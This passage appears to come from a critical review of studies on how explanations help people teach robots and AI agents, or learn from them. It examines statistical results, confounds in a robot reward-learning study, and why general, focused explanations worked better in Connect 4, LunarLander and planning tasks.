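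After ten questions, the learned reward was significantly better with explanations than without them (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) and with the informed prior than with the uninformed one (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001). Explanations helped significantly more with the informed prior (interaction F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). Explanations alone and the informed prior alone were each better than neither, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.976).

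These effects are very large. The F value for explanations corresponds to a d_z of about 2.4, and the difference between having both aids and neither was 5.84. A study of 12 people can easily detect effects of this size, so the small sample is not the main concern. But the effects may be this large partly because everyone started from the same simulated demonstrations, which the researchers generated with a single random seed. Another set of demonstrations could give a different result, just as another training run can make a repaired agent look better or worse.

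The explanations in the user study also always named the missing feature, which the robot would have to identify itself in practice. In simulations where the algorithm identified the feature, it sometimes flagged one that the demonstrations had already covered, which made the learned reward worse until the answers corrected it. The user study therefore estimates the value of a correct explanation, as an oracle condition would.

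As in the first study, the inference model changes when the robot gives an explanation. The algorithm sets β to zero for every feature except the one named in the explanation, so it treats each answer as a judgement about that feature alone. It also chooses different pairs of movements, because a pair that differs only in other features would be uninformative under this model. Merker and colleagues say that only the prior and the explanation varied between conditions, but adding an explanation changed both the message to the person and the algorithm. They do not report the check that removed the significant differences in the first study.

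A clean test would vary the message and the inference model separately. Reanalysing the recorded answers could provide a partial check, but the algorithm chose the questions on the assumption that people were following the message.

Another reason for caution comes from the researchers' simulations, in which the teacher followed the message exactly and ignored every other feature. In all four settings, when the robot used the standard method with these explanations but without the informed prior, its reward levelled off below that of the standard method with no explanations. The teacher's answers never corrected the robot's false beliefs about irrelevant objects or showed how to balance the named feature against the others. Even with the informed prior, when only one feature was missing, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined.

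With real people, explanations improved the learned reward even under the uninformed prior (p = 0.001). Ten questions may have been too few for the disadvantage to appear. Alternatively, real people may have had trouble weighing every feature at once, which the simulated teacher did easily. In that case, the explanations would have helped by directing people's attention, which can be useful even when they already have all the facts. The study does not distinguish these possibilities.

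Participants' own reports are the best evidence that the message affected them. Their average reported workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale when the robot gave explanations, and they found the questions easier to answer. Changing β could not by itself have made the task feel easier, but the different pairs of movements might have. Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all the features.

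### Information that people could reuse

The explanations associated with better results were mostly ones people could apply to new cases. In Connect 4, "Play column 4" or a list of each column's value is correct for only one board, but knowing that a move blocks an opponent's win helps on any board where the opponent has three in a row. The planning flowcharts were also general, because they showed people which positions to look at and when to stop, whatever the rewards in the tree.

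General explanations did not always help, however. The full explanations in LunarLander used the same general concepts as the successful ones, but listed so many at each step that a learner couldn't tell which mattered. The successful version selected the important concepts and covered several steps at once. The speed of the game may matter too, because a sentence about every engine burn can go out of date before anyone uses it, as may have happened with the agent's announcements in Overcooked.

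In the robot studies, the successful explanation identified the gap in the robot's knowledge, while people who saw the rollout had to infer the gap from a single movement and often got it wrong. In Narayan's study, the self-explanation group received no more information than the control group, so they could benefit only by thinking harder about the same demonstrations. The erroneous-example group also learned that one path on each practice map was wrong, but had to work out why. Some people who were asked to write explanations wrote very little.

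The explanations that worked were also the closest to what the experimenters scored, which may be why they worked. The concepts in Connect 4 earned points directly, the flowcharts described a nearly optimal strategy, and the robot's algorithm gave extra weight to the feature it had just named. The best evidence against this account comes from LunarLander, where the full explanations named the same rewarded concepts as the shortened ones but did not help. However, that comparison had only 15 people per group, and they took the test straight after the lesson.
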